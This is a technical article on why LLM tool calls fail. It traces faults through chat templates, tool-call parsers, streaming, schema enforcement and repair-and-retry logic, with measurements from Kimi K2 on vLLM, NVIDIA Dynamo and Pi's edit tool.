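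The alternatives are inside `step` because OpenAI's strict mode does not allow them at the top level of a schema. The harness also has to handle each alternative correctly. If it treats `problem` as a formatting failure and asks again, it pushes the model back towards inventing an edit. Request settings can also prevent the model from choosing to make no call, since `tool_choice: required` requires one even when no tool fits.

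Lee's models stopped abstaining in some cases where abstaining was correct, even though `None` was always available. A schema therefore needs a valid way to abstain, but including one does not guarantee that the model will use it. Developers should include requests that need no tool in their tests and compare the results with and without the grammar. If the model correctly abstains less often with the grammar, the harness can let it decide in free text whether to act and apply the schema only once it has chosen a tool, as structural tags already do.

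## Chat templates and tool-call parsers in the serving software

A tool call may never reach the harness, even when the grammar permits it and the model writes it correctly. Serving software converts the harness's request into tokens and the model's reply into structured data, and an error in either conversion can look like a mistake by the model. When a developer first ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on the serving engine vLLM, a test of 4,000 requests produced 218 usable tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

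### One call in two notations

Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the harness offers a tool called `get_weather`. The request goes through these steps:

1. The harness sends the server a list of messages and the tool definitions.
2. The chat template, usually a short program in the template language Jinja, arranges them in the layout the model saw in training, with special tokens around each message. The prompt ends with the tokens that open the assistant's turn.
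3. The model writes the call in its own notation.
4. The tool-call parser finds the call in the reply and converts it into a structured record.
5. The harness runs the tool and sends the result back with the whole conversation, and the template converts the earlier call into the model's notation again.

In step 3, Kimi K2 would write something like this, where the words in capitals stand for special tokens:

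```
CALLS-BEGIN CALL-BEGIN functions.get_weather:0 ARGUMENTS-BEGIN
{"city": "San Francisco", "metric": "celsius"} CALL-END CALLS-END
```

Some Llama models write the same call in the style of Python:

```
[get_weather(city='San Francisco', metric='celsius')]
```

The parser should turn both into the same record:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": "{\"city\": \"San Francisco\", \"metric\": \"celsius\"}"}
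```

Each notation needs its own parser. vLLM's documentation, *Tool Calling*, lists more than twenty, and the operator selects one with a flag when starting the server. The parser for Python-style calls can't handle a reply that contains both prose and a call, partly because the Llama 3.2 models write no marker where a call begins. A server with the wrong parser can miss every call. Blanco (2026), in *vLLM 0.31 llega a 100% de precisión en tool calling*, gives the example of a server that runs Qwen2.5 with a Llama parser, which never finds a match, so the calls arrive as ordinary text.

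Some mismatches cause an error, although the worst of Kimi K2's problems did not. One of Mistral's templates requires call identifiers of exactly nine digits and raises an exception when it receives the longer ones that vLLM generates. vLLM supplies a modified template that keeps only the last nine digits.

### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how the developer found those problems with the K2 Vendor Verifier, Moonshot's test for companies and software that serve its models. The test sends 4,000 requests and checks the resulting tool calls against their schemas:

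| Server | Replies that ended in a tool call | Valid calls | Schema errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

In the first run, 88 percent of the tool calls the model made were valid. The bigger problem was about a thousand missing calls, where the model had answered in plain text instead. To find out why, the developer applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to the server's raw completions endpoint, which applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template.

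Kimi's template adds the tokens that open the assistant's turn only if it receives the setting `add_generation_prompt=True`. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template function declares by name. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM silently dropped it. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of starting an assistant turn. Moonshot fixed this by declaring the setting. The developer also proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard settings through.

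The next fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When an assistant message contained only a call, its text was an empty string, which vLLM converted into its standard internal form, a list with one empty text item. Kimi's template handled only strings, so it printed the list itself into the prompt, and the assistant's earlier turn began with `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, followed by the call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

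The last fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 is supposed to label its calls with identifiers such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser took the function's name from the part after the full stop. The model sometimes wrote `search:2` instead. The parser then had no full stop to split at, so it raised an error and discarded the whole call, even if its arguments were valid.

The model had copied the short form of the identifiers from the conversation history. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company's own service had generated these short identifiers, and they ended up in the test conversations. That service renames old identifiers before the model reads them, but vLLM did not. Moonshot now adds the missing prefix in the test data and advises providers to do the same with their users' conversations. Fixing the two template faults also made the short form less common.

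### What the repaired server still got wrong

After the fixes, vLLM returned 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, a schema accuracy of 76 percent. These figures are from the post's table and match Moonshot's published results, but the post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors.

Schema accuracy had been 88 percent before the fixes, so it fell while the number of valid calls more than quadrupled. A developer who tracked only that percentage would have concluded that the repairs had made the server worse. Moonshot's test therefore has a second measure, trigger similarity, which compares the requests on which a server calls a tool with those on which Moonshot's service does. It is an F1 score, calculated from precision $P$, the share of the server's calls that the official service also made, and recall $R$, the share of the official service's calls that the server also made:

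$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the repaired server, $P$ was 81.96 percent and $R$ was 85.24 percent, and their harmonic mean was 83.57 percent. The totals imply that both servers called a tool on 1,086 requests, only vLLM on 239, and only Moonshot's service on 188. Because the model samples its replies, repeated runs of Moonshot's service matched its own baseline only 84 percent of the time on average. By this measure, vLLM was about as good as the official service at deciding when to call a tool.

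Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were not included in the request. For example, the model called an image generator, `img_gen`, that appeared only in the conversation history. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to limit the model to the tools in the request. The service's zero errors in 1,286 calls are therefore a result of both the model and the Enforcer. vLLM had no equivalent component at the time.

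### The same model at different providers

Moonshot ran the test on other services as well. These are some of its results from 15 November 2025 for the same version of Kimi K2:

| Service | Replies that ended in a tool call | Schema accuracy | Trigger similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% |
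| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Every call from Groq was valid, but Groq's service often differed from Moonshot's on whether to make a call. Six services, including vLLM and SGLang, had schema accuracies between 72 and 76 percent. The narrow range suggests a common cause, perhaps the lack of an Enforcer, although the results don't break the errors down by type.

A provider that scores well with one model may not score well with another. On the same day, DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 100 percent with this version of Kimi K2 and 86.9 percent with the reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking.

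### Schema enforcement in vLLM

An earlier version of vLLM's *Tool Calling* warned that the engine applies no schema during decoding when the choice to call a tool is left to the model. The current version says the engine can enforce schemas through XGrammar's structural tags. Enforcement is automatic if the harness names a function or requires a call. If the choice is left to the model, at least one tool must have `strict: true`, and the selected parser must support the tags.

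That support has grown model by model. In May 2026, vLLM merged *feat* (Seven-Streams, 2026), which reported a test of Qwen3.6-27B on 100 simple requests. With the tags on, every call matched its schema and 94 percent were correct.

In October 2026, the hosting company Ubicloud reported in *Fixing Tool-Call Accuracy in vLLM* that enforcement had solved the problem for newer models. Ubicloud said it had maintained its own modified copy of vLLM to reach 100 percent schema accuracy with Kimi and DeepSeek models, and that version 0.31 of the standard software now made this possible. According to Blanco's account of the post, Kimi K2.6 scored 92 percent on vLLM 0.28. With enforcement on in version 0.31, it scored 100 percent on Moonshot's test, which now has 2,000 requests.

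The new version has a server setting, `--tool-strict-level`, so enforcement no longer depends on each harness marking its tools as strict. CodeReport Global's *vLLM Tool Calls Wrong?* (2026) lists three levels: `auto` follows the request and the parser's defaults, `function` enforces the call's markup and the tool's name, and `parameter` also enforces the arguments of every tool.

Ubicloud sells access to such models and benefits from a perfect score, and vLLM's documentation describes the mechanism but gives no comparable measurement. The result is still plausible, given how constrained decoding works, but it concerns only the format. For functions that the harness names in advance, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

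Enforcement is off by default because, according to Blanco, it breaks gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1. A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, explains the cause for Qwen. vLLM used to force all models to write calls as JSON, but Qwen 3.6 learned an XML notation in training. The first grammars for the native notation then caused bugs with speculative decoding and when a model moved from reasoning to a tool call. A test of 100 simple requests could easily miss such bugs, which may be why Seven-Streams found no schema errors with a Qwen 3.6 model.

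Enforcement can also be absent without warning. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models across many servers, enables structural tags by default. If a parser doesn't support them, the server still accepts the request and extracts tool calls from free text.

### Markers split and merged in streaming

Many harnesses request streaming, in which the server sends the reply in chunks while the model is still generating it. The parser has to recognise a call before it has the whole text. If a closing tag such as `</function>` arrives as `</func` and `tion>`, the parser must hold back the first piece until it has the second. Otherwise the harness receives a stray fragment as text, and the parser misses the end of the call. A vLLM parser has separate functions for complete and streamed replies, so the same output can produce different results with and without streaming.

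Parsers can also fail when a chunk contains more than one token. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem, which arose when the company connected its coding models to open-source parsers that assumed one token per chunk. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens at once, and vLLM also merges chunks when the model generates tokens faster than the client reads them. If a chunk held both the marker that ends the reasoning and the first words of the answer, the parser processed the marker and dropped the words, which looked exactly like the model misusing its special tokens.

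Poolside found another fault in how a parser detected the end of the reasoning. The parser searched the whole prompt for a closing reasoning marker, but the Laguna models keep reasoning from earlier turns in the prompt. From the second turn on, the parser could find an old marker and treat the new reasoning as finished. Poolside contributed parsers to vLLM that search only the current turn and accept chunks of any size.

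Proxies between the server and the harness can cause similar damage. When a model makes several calls at once, each streamed piece carries an index that shows which call it belongs to. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in serving software, describes a proxy that reset this index to zero for every chunk. A harness that received weather requests for two cities would join their arguments into one string:

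```
{"city": "San Francisco"}{"city": "Seattle"}
```

The string is not valid JSON, although the model and its server handled both calls correctly. *FailureAtlas* classifies the fault as silent because the proxy reports no error.

### Tool calls left in the reasoning text

With a reasoning model, the server needs a second parser to separate the reasoning from the rest of the reply. If this parser captures too much text, a tool call ends up in the reasoning field, which the harness doesn't check for calls. NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)* therefore tells operators to pair each tool-call parser with the matching reasoning parser.

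NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) shows how much damage this can do. In June 2026, NVIDIA ran a set of test requests against release 1.2.0 and a newer development version, and sorted the failures by probable cause:

| Model | Failures, release 1.2.0 | Caused by serving | Failures, newer version | Caused by serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 | 2 of 36 | 0 |
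| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 | 14 of 48 | 2 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 | 4 of 46 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 of 48 | 4 | 3 of 48 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 | 2 of 46 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1 of 48 | 1 | 0 of 46 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 of 46 | 0 |

Of Kimi K2.6's 21 serving failures, three were timeouts. The other 18 occurred at the boundary between the parsers and the interface, where tool calls stayed in the reasoning text and parts of some final answers went to the wrong field. After the fixes, the model failed only one scenario, once with streaming and once without. It asked for clarification instead of carrying out a search, and NVIDIA attributes this failure to the model.

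By contrast, most of GPT-OSS 120B's failures came from the model itself, which often made one call when the task needed several, and the newer software made no difference. Across all seven models, serving faults caused 32 of 51 failures in the release and 9 of 25 in the newer version. These counts are small, and the same faulty scenario can count twice because NVIDIA ran scenarios both with and without streaming.

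Most of the remaining serving faults were delimiter collisions, in which an argument contained text that looked like a marker. The parser changed that text or, in Gemma's case, cut off an SQL query before it.

### Separating model faults from serving faults

CodeReport Global and NVIDIA both give rules for a first guess at the cause:

| What the harness observes | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Error at start-up, or a rejected request | Parser setting or chat template |
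| Call notation in the text or the reasoning | Tool-call parser or reasoning parser |
| Valid JSON with the wrong fields | Schema enforcement is off |
| Failure only with streaming | Streaming parser or a proxy |
| Clean reply, but no call or the wrong one | Model |

The last row is the least reliable. In the first Kimi K2 run, the replies were clean text with no tool call, but the cause was a faulty prompt. A developer can check for this by building the prompt by hand and sending it to the raw completions endpoint, as the Kimi K2 developer did.

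The input token count can reveal a fault in the prompt. CodeReport Global describes a bug in vLLM 0.32.0 that affected DeepSeek-V4.1 when reasoning was on and the request offered no tools. The prompt had 32 tokens, and the count stayed at 32 after a policy of about 250 tokens was added as a developer message. The server had dropped the message, so the model could not have followed the policy.

Poolside reports that a missing line break or an extra space in the prompt can noticeably worsen the performance of a model trained on a slightly different layout. During training, Poolside's software therefore renders the conversation with the production template after every reply and checks that the result exactly matches the text the model saw and wrote.

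On the output side, the raw reply shows whether the model wrote a call that the parser should have accepted. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) applied four extraction rules to stored replies. In 4,254 first turns, the server never missed a call that its own extractor would have accepted. The unread attempts either lacked recognisable markers or had contents that were malformed or broke a strict rule. An empty list of tool calls therefore does not prove a parser bug, although a different parser might have read some of those attempts. By this standard, even Kimi K2's `search:2` would count as the model's error, because the identifier broke the official format.

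The harness has to save the reply before the parser processes it. A successful parse moves the call to its own field and may leave the text field empty, with nothing to parse again.

Token identifiers can answer questions that the text alone can't, such as whether a marker in the reply was a real special token. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) used them to trace one fault to gpt-oss-120b, which sometimes left out a control token or ran it together with adjacent text. The parser then returned a call with no arguments, or a tool name made up of `shell`, a control marker and the word `commentary`. No parser setting would have restored the missing tokens, but the request succeeded on a retry.

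CodeReport Global offers a short script that tests streaming by sending the same weather request with and without it. The script checks only that the arguments parse as JSON, so it prints "parity passed" even if the two replies name different cities. Comparing the replies wouldn't be enough either, because the model may write something different each time. A better test is to save the tokens of one reply and run them through both parser functions, in chunks of different sizes. *FailureAtlas* reproduces the proxy fault similarly, by feeding recorded chunks through the faulty code.

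The remaining test is to send the same requests to another provider, preferably the model's developer. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announces a broader successor to the K2 Vendor Verifier, reports that wrong decoding settings explained many of the poor results users had complained about. Temperature and top-p should therefore match before anyone compares parsers. The test should also be repeated on the developer's service to show how much results vary by chance. If another provider's results differ by more than that, the cause is probably in its serving, but not necessarily in the template or parser. Some providers compress the model's weights to save memory, which can also worsen its output.

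## Validation, repair and retry

When a reply arrives, the harness can run the call it contains, repair the call first, ask the model again or stop. It still has to make this choice under constrained decoding, because a grammar can't check every rule and decoding engines reject some schemas. Rejecting too many replies wastes model calls, but accepting too many may lead the harness to carry out an action that the model never requested.

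### From reply to accepted call

This procedure allows one attempt and two retries:

```
prompt = request
for attempt in 1, 2, 3:
    reply = call_model(prompt)
    save(reply)                         # the raw text, before any change
    if reply is a refusal or was cut off: stop(reason)
    text = extract(reply)               # remove a fence, find the object
    data = parse(text), or else parse(repair(text))
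    if neither version parses:
        errors = the parser's message
    else:
        errors = schema_errors(data) + rule_errors(data)
    if there are no errors: return data     # accept
    prompt = request + reply + errors       # retry
stop("no valid call after 3 attempts")
```

The loop exits early on refusals and cut-off replies because an error message about format would help with neither. `schema_errors` compares the object with its JSON Schema, and `rule_errors` checks rules that the schema can't express. The edit tool needs two such rules: the old text must occur exactly once in the file at `path`, and the new text must differ from it.

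Suppose the model answers the timeout request with this call, inside a code fence:

```
{"path": "app/config.py", "old_text": "TIMEOUT=30", "new_text": "TIMEOUT = 60", "unique": true,}
```

Besides the fence, the call has a trailing comma, a field the schema does not allow, and old text that is missing spaces that the file has.

| Step | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | removes the fence | finds the object |
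| Parse | fails at the trailing comma | succeeds |
| Repair syntax | deletes the comma, and the object parses | not needed |
| Validate the schema | rejects `unique` | passes |
| Check rules across fields | can't find `TIMEOUT=30` in the file | passes |
| Decide | retry | accept |

The harness fixes two faults itself and reports the other two in one message, which lists the permitted fields and quotes the line `TIMEOUT = 30` from the file. If it reported only the first, the model would probably need another retry to fix the second. Verma's harness lost retries this way when code fences hid overlong fields.

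Geng and colleagues point out that validation in Python skips format checks by default, so a validator may accept any string where the schema specifies a date.

All these checks have to finish before the tool runs, because a retry after a half-completed action could send the same email twice. A valid call can still fail to achieve its purpose, so Sypherd and Belle recommend evaluating each step of an agent's plan after execution as well.

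### Repairs, from safe to risky

Deleting a comma is much cheaper than another model call. But a repaired object can pass every later check, so if the repair changes the meaning, nothing downstream will reveal it. These are the common repairs, roughly in order of risk:

| Repair | Harmless case | Case that changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fence | a fence around the whole object | almost none |
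| Fix escapes | `\s` becomes `\\s` | another backslash in the same string stays wrong |
| Convert types | `"60"` becomes `60` | `"007"` becomes `7` |
| Drop unknown fields | an empty `note` | `"dry_run": true` |
| Close an unfinished object | only the last brace is missing | the text stops halfway through a function |
| Guess a missing value | the tool has a documented default | `path` becomes the last file the agent opened |

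Removing a fence leaves the object unchanged, but fixing escapes can corrupt its values. The backslashes that caused trouble in LaTeX formulas also occur in Windows paths. In `{"path": "C:\temp\scripts"}`, the harness doubles the invalid backslash before `scripts` and leaves the valid `\t` alone. The repaired object parses, but its path contains a tab instead of a backslash followed by `t`. If one backslash in a string is invalid, the others may be wrong too, so the harness should prompt the model again.

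Whether a value can be safely converted to another type depends on what the field is for. A timeout of `"60"` can safely become a number, but an identifier of `"007"` would lose its leading zeros. In Python, calling `bool()` on a string can also give the wrong value, because it returns `True` for every non-empty string, including `"false"`.

An unknown field may be meaningless or may carry an instruction. If a model adds `"dry_run": true` to a deletion call and the harness drops the field, a call meant as a test performs a real deletion. *BatchDAG* (Walia, 2026) describes a business-analytics system that drops all unknown fields on purpose. Its planner, a language model, often invents settings such as `max_tokens` and `output_mode`, and filtering them out means Walia doesn't have to adjust the prompt for each new model. The plans consist of steps that query, search and analyse data, so losing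 a setting does less harm there than in a tool that deletes files.

Closing an unfinished object is dangerous when the model ran out of tokens inside a long string. The harness adds a quotation mark and a brace, the call becomes valid, and the edit tool replaces a block of code with only the first half of the new code. Guessing a missing value is worse, because the harness then chooses part of the action. Many projects have the line `TIMEOUT = 30` in several files, so an edit with a guessed path could change the wrong file without an error.

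Everything below the second row of the table can therefore change a call without notice, and even the second row can leave a wrong value. To limit the damage, a harness can parse strictly first, repair only what fails, and log each repair with the model and tool names. It can also mention the repair in the tool's result. Otherwise the faulty call stays in the conversation looking like a successful example, and models copy such examples, as Kimi K2 did with its short identifiers.

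### Three ways to ask again

The simplest retry discards the reply and sends the same prompt again. This works when the failure came from random sampling, such as an unlikely token early in the reply. It does little against a consistent fault, and at temperature zero the model will usually repeat the mistake.

A retry can also append the failed reply and the validator's errors to the prompt, as in the pseudocode. This gives the model information it lacked the first time, such as which field was too long. But the prompt grows with each attempt, and a misleading error message can lead the model to try to fix the wrong fault.

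The third method is a separate repair call. The harness sends the broken text, the schema and the errors to a model, often a smaller one. It leaves out the rest of the conversation, which keeps the prompt short and the call cheap. The repair model can restore a missing bracket, but without the task it has no way to determine which file the user meant. If the schema requires a `path`, the model may invent one.

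Rewriting can damage content even when nothing is missing, as it did to some correct drafts in Reddy and colleagues' tests. Fixing brackets is easier, but it's still sensible to restrict repair calls to syntax and to check that the repaired object's values appear in the original text.

### Retries compared with constrained decoding

In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared the first two methods with the providers' own structured-output features. They used the 9,558 real schemas that Geng and colleagues had collected, allowed up to five retries, and counted a schema as covered if the final output passed a validator.

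| Model and method | Valid on first attempt | Valid in the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, structured output | – | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, same prompt again | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano, errors appended | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, structured output | – | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, same prompt again | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, errors appended | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

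*Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports in its abstract that validation feedback achieved 95 percent coverage, compared with as little as 50 percent for popular constrained decoders, and typically took 1 to 3 seconds longer per schema.

Retries explain only 8 points of that gap, since GPT-5 nano's first attempt without a constraint beat structured output by 36 points. Structured output did badly mostly because it could not handle the schemas, as Geng and colleagues had already found with OpenAI's service.

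The results by type of schema, from runs with reasoning turned on, show where feedback helps. The figures are percentages of schemas covered:

| Schemas | GPT-5 nano: structured output | Same prompt | Errors appended | Gemini 2.5 Flash: structured output | Same prompt | Errors appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 97.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Kubernetes | 59.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 88.5 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
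| GitHub, second-hardest set | 33.4 | 91.7 | 95.5 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 94.2 |
| GitHub, hardest set | 9.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 16.5 | 87.2 | 93.3 |

On the two hardest sets, appending the errors to the prompt eliminated 41 to 52 percent of the failures that remained after retrying with the same prompt. On function calls and Kubernetes files it made almost no difference, because a plain retry already fixed nearly everything that could be fixed. Including the errors was also slightly faster overall despite the longer prompts, presumably because it took fewer attempts.

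The first row matters most for agents. On function calls, structured output came within two points of the retry loop and needed only one model call. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark weights every schema equally, although real use may concentrate on schemas that constrained decoders handle well. They also expect constrained decoding to remain useful for formats that models have seen much less often in training than JSON.

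Coverage measures only whether the output is valid, so it doesn't compare the quality of the content the two methods produce. A developer can use both methods, with strict mode for tools whose schemas the provider accepts and validation with feedback for the remaining schemas, as well as for length limits and cross-field rules that strict mode doesn't enforce.

### Defaults that nobody notices

Even after five retries, 2 to 6 percent of the schemas in those tests still had no valid object. When retries run out, a harness should report the failure and stop, but many substitute a default and continue.

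In an early version of Walia's system, the planner put a plan in a code fence, the parser failed, and the system silently fell back to a single-step plan. A user whose question needed several searches and a comparison could still have received an answer, but a worse one. Forcing JSON output fixed the fault immediately, but the new mode wrapped lists in an object, which the software then had to unwrap. Walia advises testing the raw bytes that a model returns, whatever the prompt specifies.

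In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe the same fault in a system they built to answer clinicians' questions. One model reads the case and chooses a specialist prompt for gastroenterology, ophthalmology or neurology, or a general one. It often wrapped its choice in code fences, although the prompt forbade them. The parser then failed, and the case took a default path without raising an error. They estimate that routing cases to specialist prompts added 3.1 points to the benchmark score, and the silent default could cancel that gain for every case it affected.

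Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system also returned empty replies, including 20 in one run of 525 cases. They changed the software to treat an empty reply as an error and retry it. If the retries run out, the user now sees a message that the model returned nothing after a certain number of attempts. After these and other changes, a later run of 525 cases had one empty reply. They credit the reliability fixes with 3 to 4 points of benchmark score. Nineteen recovered replies at the system's average score would add a little over 2 points, so if the estimate is right, some of the gain came from elsewhere, perhaps from correct routing.

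A person can understand their message, but another program could mistake it for an answer because it arrives in a text field. A harness should also report failure in a separate status field.

In research, a default can end up in the data. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each round, an agent returned a JSON object with its choice, GREEN to cooperate or BROWN to defect. If ten attempts failed, because of malformed JSON or a server outage, the software recorded GREEN.

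If a model cooperates in 30 percent of its valid replies, and the 5 percent of its decisions that fail all ten attempts default to cooperation, its measured cooperation rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30, or 33.5 percent. The timing of the failures could mislead even more, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues noticed that format errors were far more frequent in the first round. Defaults would therefore raise measured cooperation at the start and make it appear to fall afterwards. An early fall is one of the human patterns the researchers looked for in models.

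They saw no parsing failures with Llama 4, the model behind their main results, so malformed JSON can't explain those results. The risk is with the weaker models among the nine they compared. The software wrote an error note into the default's `reasoning` field, so an analyst could find the affected choices. But deleting those choices afterwards would not undo their influence, because each choice also goes into the neighbours' prompts for the next round.

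Stopping with a visible error loses one result and shows the developer where to look. Substituting a default value loses the same result, but the default passes validation, counts as a success and feeds into later steps. It also pushes every failed case in the same direction, so the errors don't average out. If a run has to continue, the harness should mark the value as a substitute and never let it trigger an action that changes anything.

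### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

Retries and repairs can hide changes in a model's behaviour as well as software bugs. In July 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher found one such change because the coding agent Pi rejects calls that don't match its schema.

Pi's edit tool takes a path and a list of edits, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. As Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, reports, two of the newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add a field that doesn't exist. For the timeout edit, such a call would look like this:

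```json
{
  "path": "app/config.py",
  "edits": [{
    "oldText": "TIMEOUT = 30",
    "newText": "TIMEOUT = 60",
    "requireUnique": true
  }]
}
```

The invented field names varied from call to call and included `type`, `id`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost`, and a second pair called `oldText2` and `newText2`. In every invalid call Ronacher inspected, the real old and new text were correct to the byte. Older Claude models did not add fields, and neither did the OpenAI Codex models he tried.

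A single request to edit a file never produced the fault. It took a long history in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines, and even then only some histories worked. Ronacher needed another user's session to reproduce it. When he continued that session, the results for Opus 4.8 were:

| Setting | Calls with invented fields |
|---|---|
| Session as recorded | about 20% |
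| Earlier reasoning removed from the history | about half as many |
| Strict mode on | none |

These rates come from a session chosen because it showed the fault, so they are a poor estimate of how often it happens in general. However, they show that a test with short, fresh prompts can miss a fault that affects a fifth of the calls in a long session.

Ronacher also suspects that the error arises just after the model closes a long string. As far as he can tell, Claude writes a simple string argument as plain text but has to write a list of objects as JSON. In Pi's tool, the model therefore has to escape several hundred tokens of source code inside a string, close the string, and then write either a brace or a comma. If it writes a comma, it has to name another field.

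### The tolerance hypothesis

Newer models do this more than older ones, and Ronacher suspects their training is the reason. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a flat edit tool with a path, an old string, a new string and an optional setting called `replace_all`. He guesses that the models have learned to expect one optional extra field in an edit. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time, which would explain why the names vary so much.

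Ronacher's second suspicion is that training doesn't penalize some errors. Claude Code's source is closed, but he read its compressed code and found that it accepts alternative names for parameters, converts types, repairs broken Unicode escapes and silently removes unknown fields. If Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement learning in a similar harness, a call with an extra field still completes the task and earns the same reward as a correct call, so training does little to make the extra field less likely.

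Anthropic has not published how it trains models to use tools, so both ideas remain hypotheses. They are also separable, since a model could become tied to Claude Code's edit format even in a harness that rejected every error. Tolerating errors would explain why they persist through training, but not how they start. Neither idea directly explains why removing earlier reasoning halved the rate.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Ronacher directly. Its *Troubleshooting tool use*, which predates his post, lists parameters that don't exist in the schema as a known symptom, attributes them to "model over-generation without strict mode", and recommends turning strict mode on. That supports Ronacher's remedy but doesn't explain why the model generates the extra fields.

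In an interview the same month, published in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that the team works closely with Anthropic's researchers. She also said that the dedicated edit tool exists mainly so that users can see and approve changes, and that Anthropic could probably remove it. Neither she nor her colleague Thariq Shihipar addressed the invented fields or said that models train inside Claude Code.

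In Verma's data, Sonnet 5 sometimes wrapped its JSON in code fences and Sonnet 4.6 never did, which is another regression between Claude versions. Training in forgiving harnesses could explain this, but so could many other changes in training. A proper test would be to train two copies of an open-weight model on the same editing tasks, one in a harness that drops unknown fields and one in a harness that rejects them, and then give both an unfamiliar schema.

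### Tolerating or rejecting a sloppy call

In the session that Ronacher studied, about one edit in five failed validation because the tool rejected extra fields, although the intended change was right in every failure he inspected. Dropping those fields would have avoided the retries, but it would have discarded a real edit if the model had ever put text into `oldText2` and `newText2`, which were empty in his example. It would also have hidden the difference between old and new models.

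Strict mode avoids this choice where the provider supports the schema. According to Ronacher, Claude Code doesn't use it, presumably because of the limits on schema complexity. He had been sceptical of constrained decoding for tool calls because it can lower quality, but says this bug changed his mind considerably.

Without strict mode, how much a harness should tolerate depends on what the tool does and who is using the harness. An agent in daily use can ignore an unknown field in a call to a search tool, log it and mention it in the result. It should reject any unknown field with a non-empty value in a call to a tool that edits or deletes, since that value might be an instruction.

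Training and testing call for more strictness. If a test harness repairs calls before scoring them, a new model can produce more malformed calls without its score dropping. Anthropic's engineering advice on evaluating tools is to avoid verifiers that reject correct responses over differences in formatting or phrasing. That makes sense for a final answer in prose, which can be worded in many ways, but tool arguments have a schema, so a test can score the outcome leniently and still count every call that needed a repair.

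## Measuring format reliability over repeated runs

If each of an agent's calls returns validly formatted output with probability $p$, and failures are independent, a run of $n$ calls has no format failure with probability $p^n$. For 200 calls at a 99.5 percent success rate, this is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37 percent, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one failure.

Retries improve this enormously, provided that they fail independently too:

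| What happens after a failure | Calls still invalid | Runs of 200 calls with none invalid |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 0.5% | 37% |
| One independent retry | 0.0025% | 99.5% |
| One retry, but a tenth of failures recur every time | 0.052% | 90.1% |
| Unlimited retries, with the same tenth recurring | 0.05% | 90.5% |

The last two rows are almost the same. Once the random failures are gone, further retries only repeat the persistent ones.

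### Why failures come in clusters

A retry usually has the same task, schema and server as the first attempt, so the cause of the failure often remains. An identifier rule that rejects a street address will reject it again, and a parser bug will discard the same kind of call again. If the harness leaves the failed reply in the prompt, the model may also copy it. In Verma's data, 24.3 percent of first attempts failed. If retries had failed independently at that rate, about 10 of the 2,896 steps would have had no valid reply after four attempts. In fact 25 had none, 24 of them from Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept exceeding the same length limits.

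When failures cluster in a few runs, more runs finish without one than if the same number of failures were spread evenly. Suppose one task in ten has a failure rate of 5 percent per call and the other nine never fail. The average is 0.5 percent per call, but 90 percent of 200-call runs finish without a failure. A developer therefore can't predict run completion from the average rate per call without also knowing how the failures are spread.

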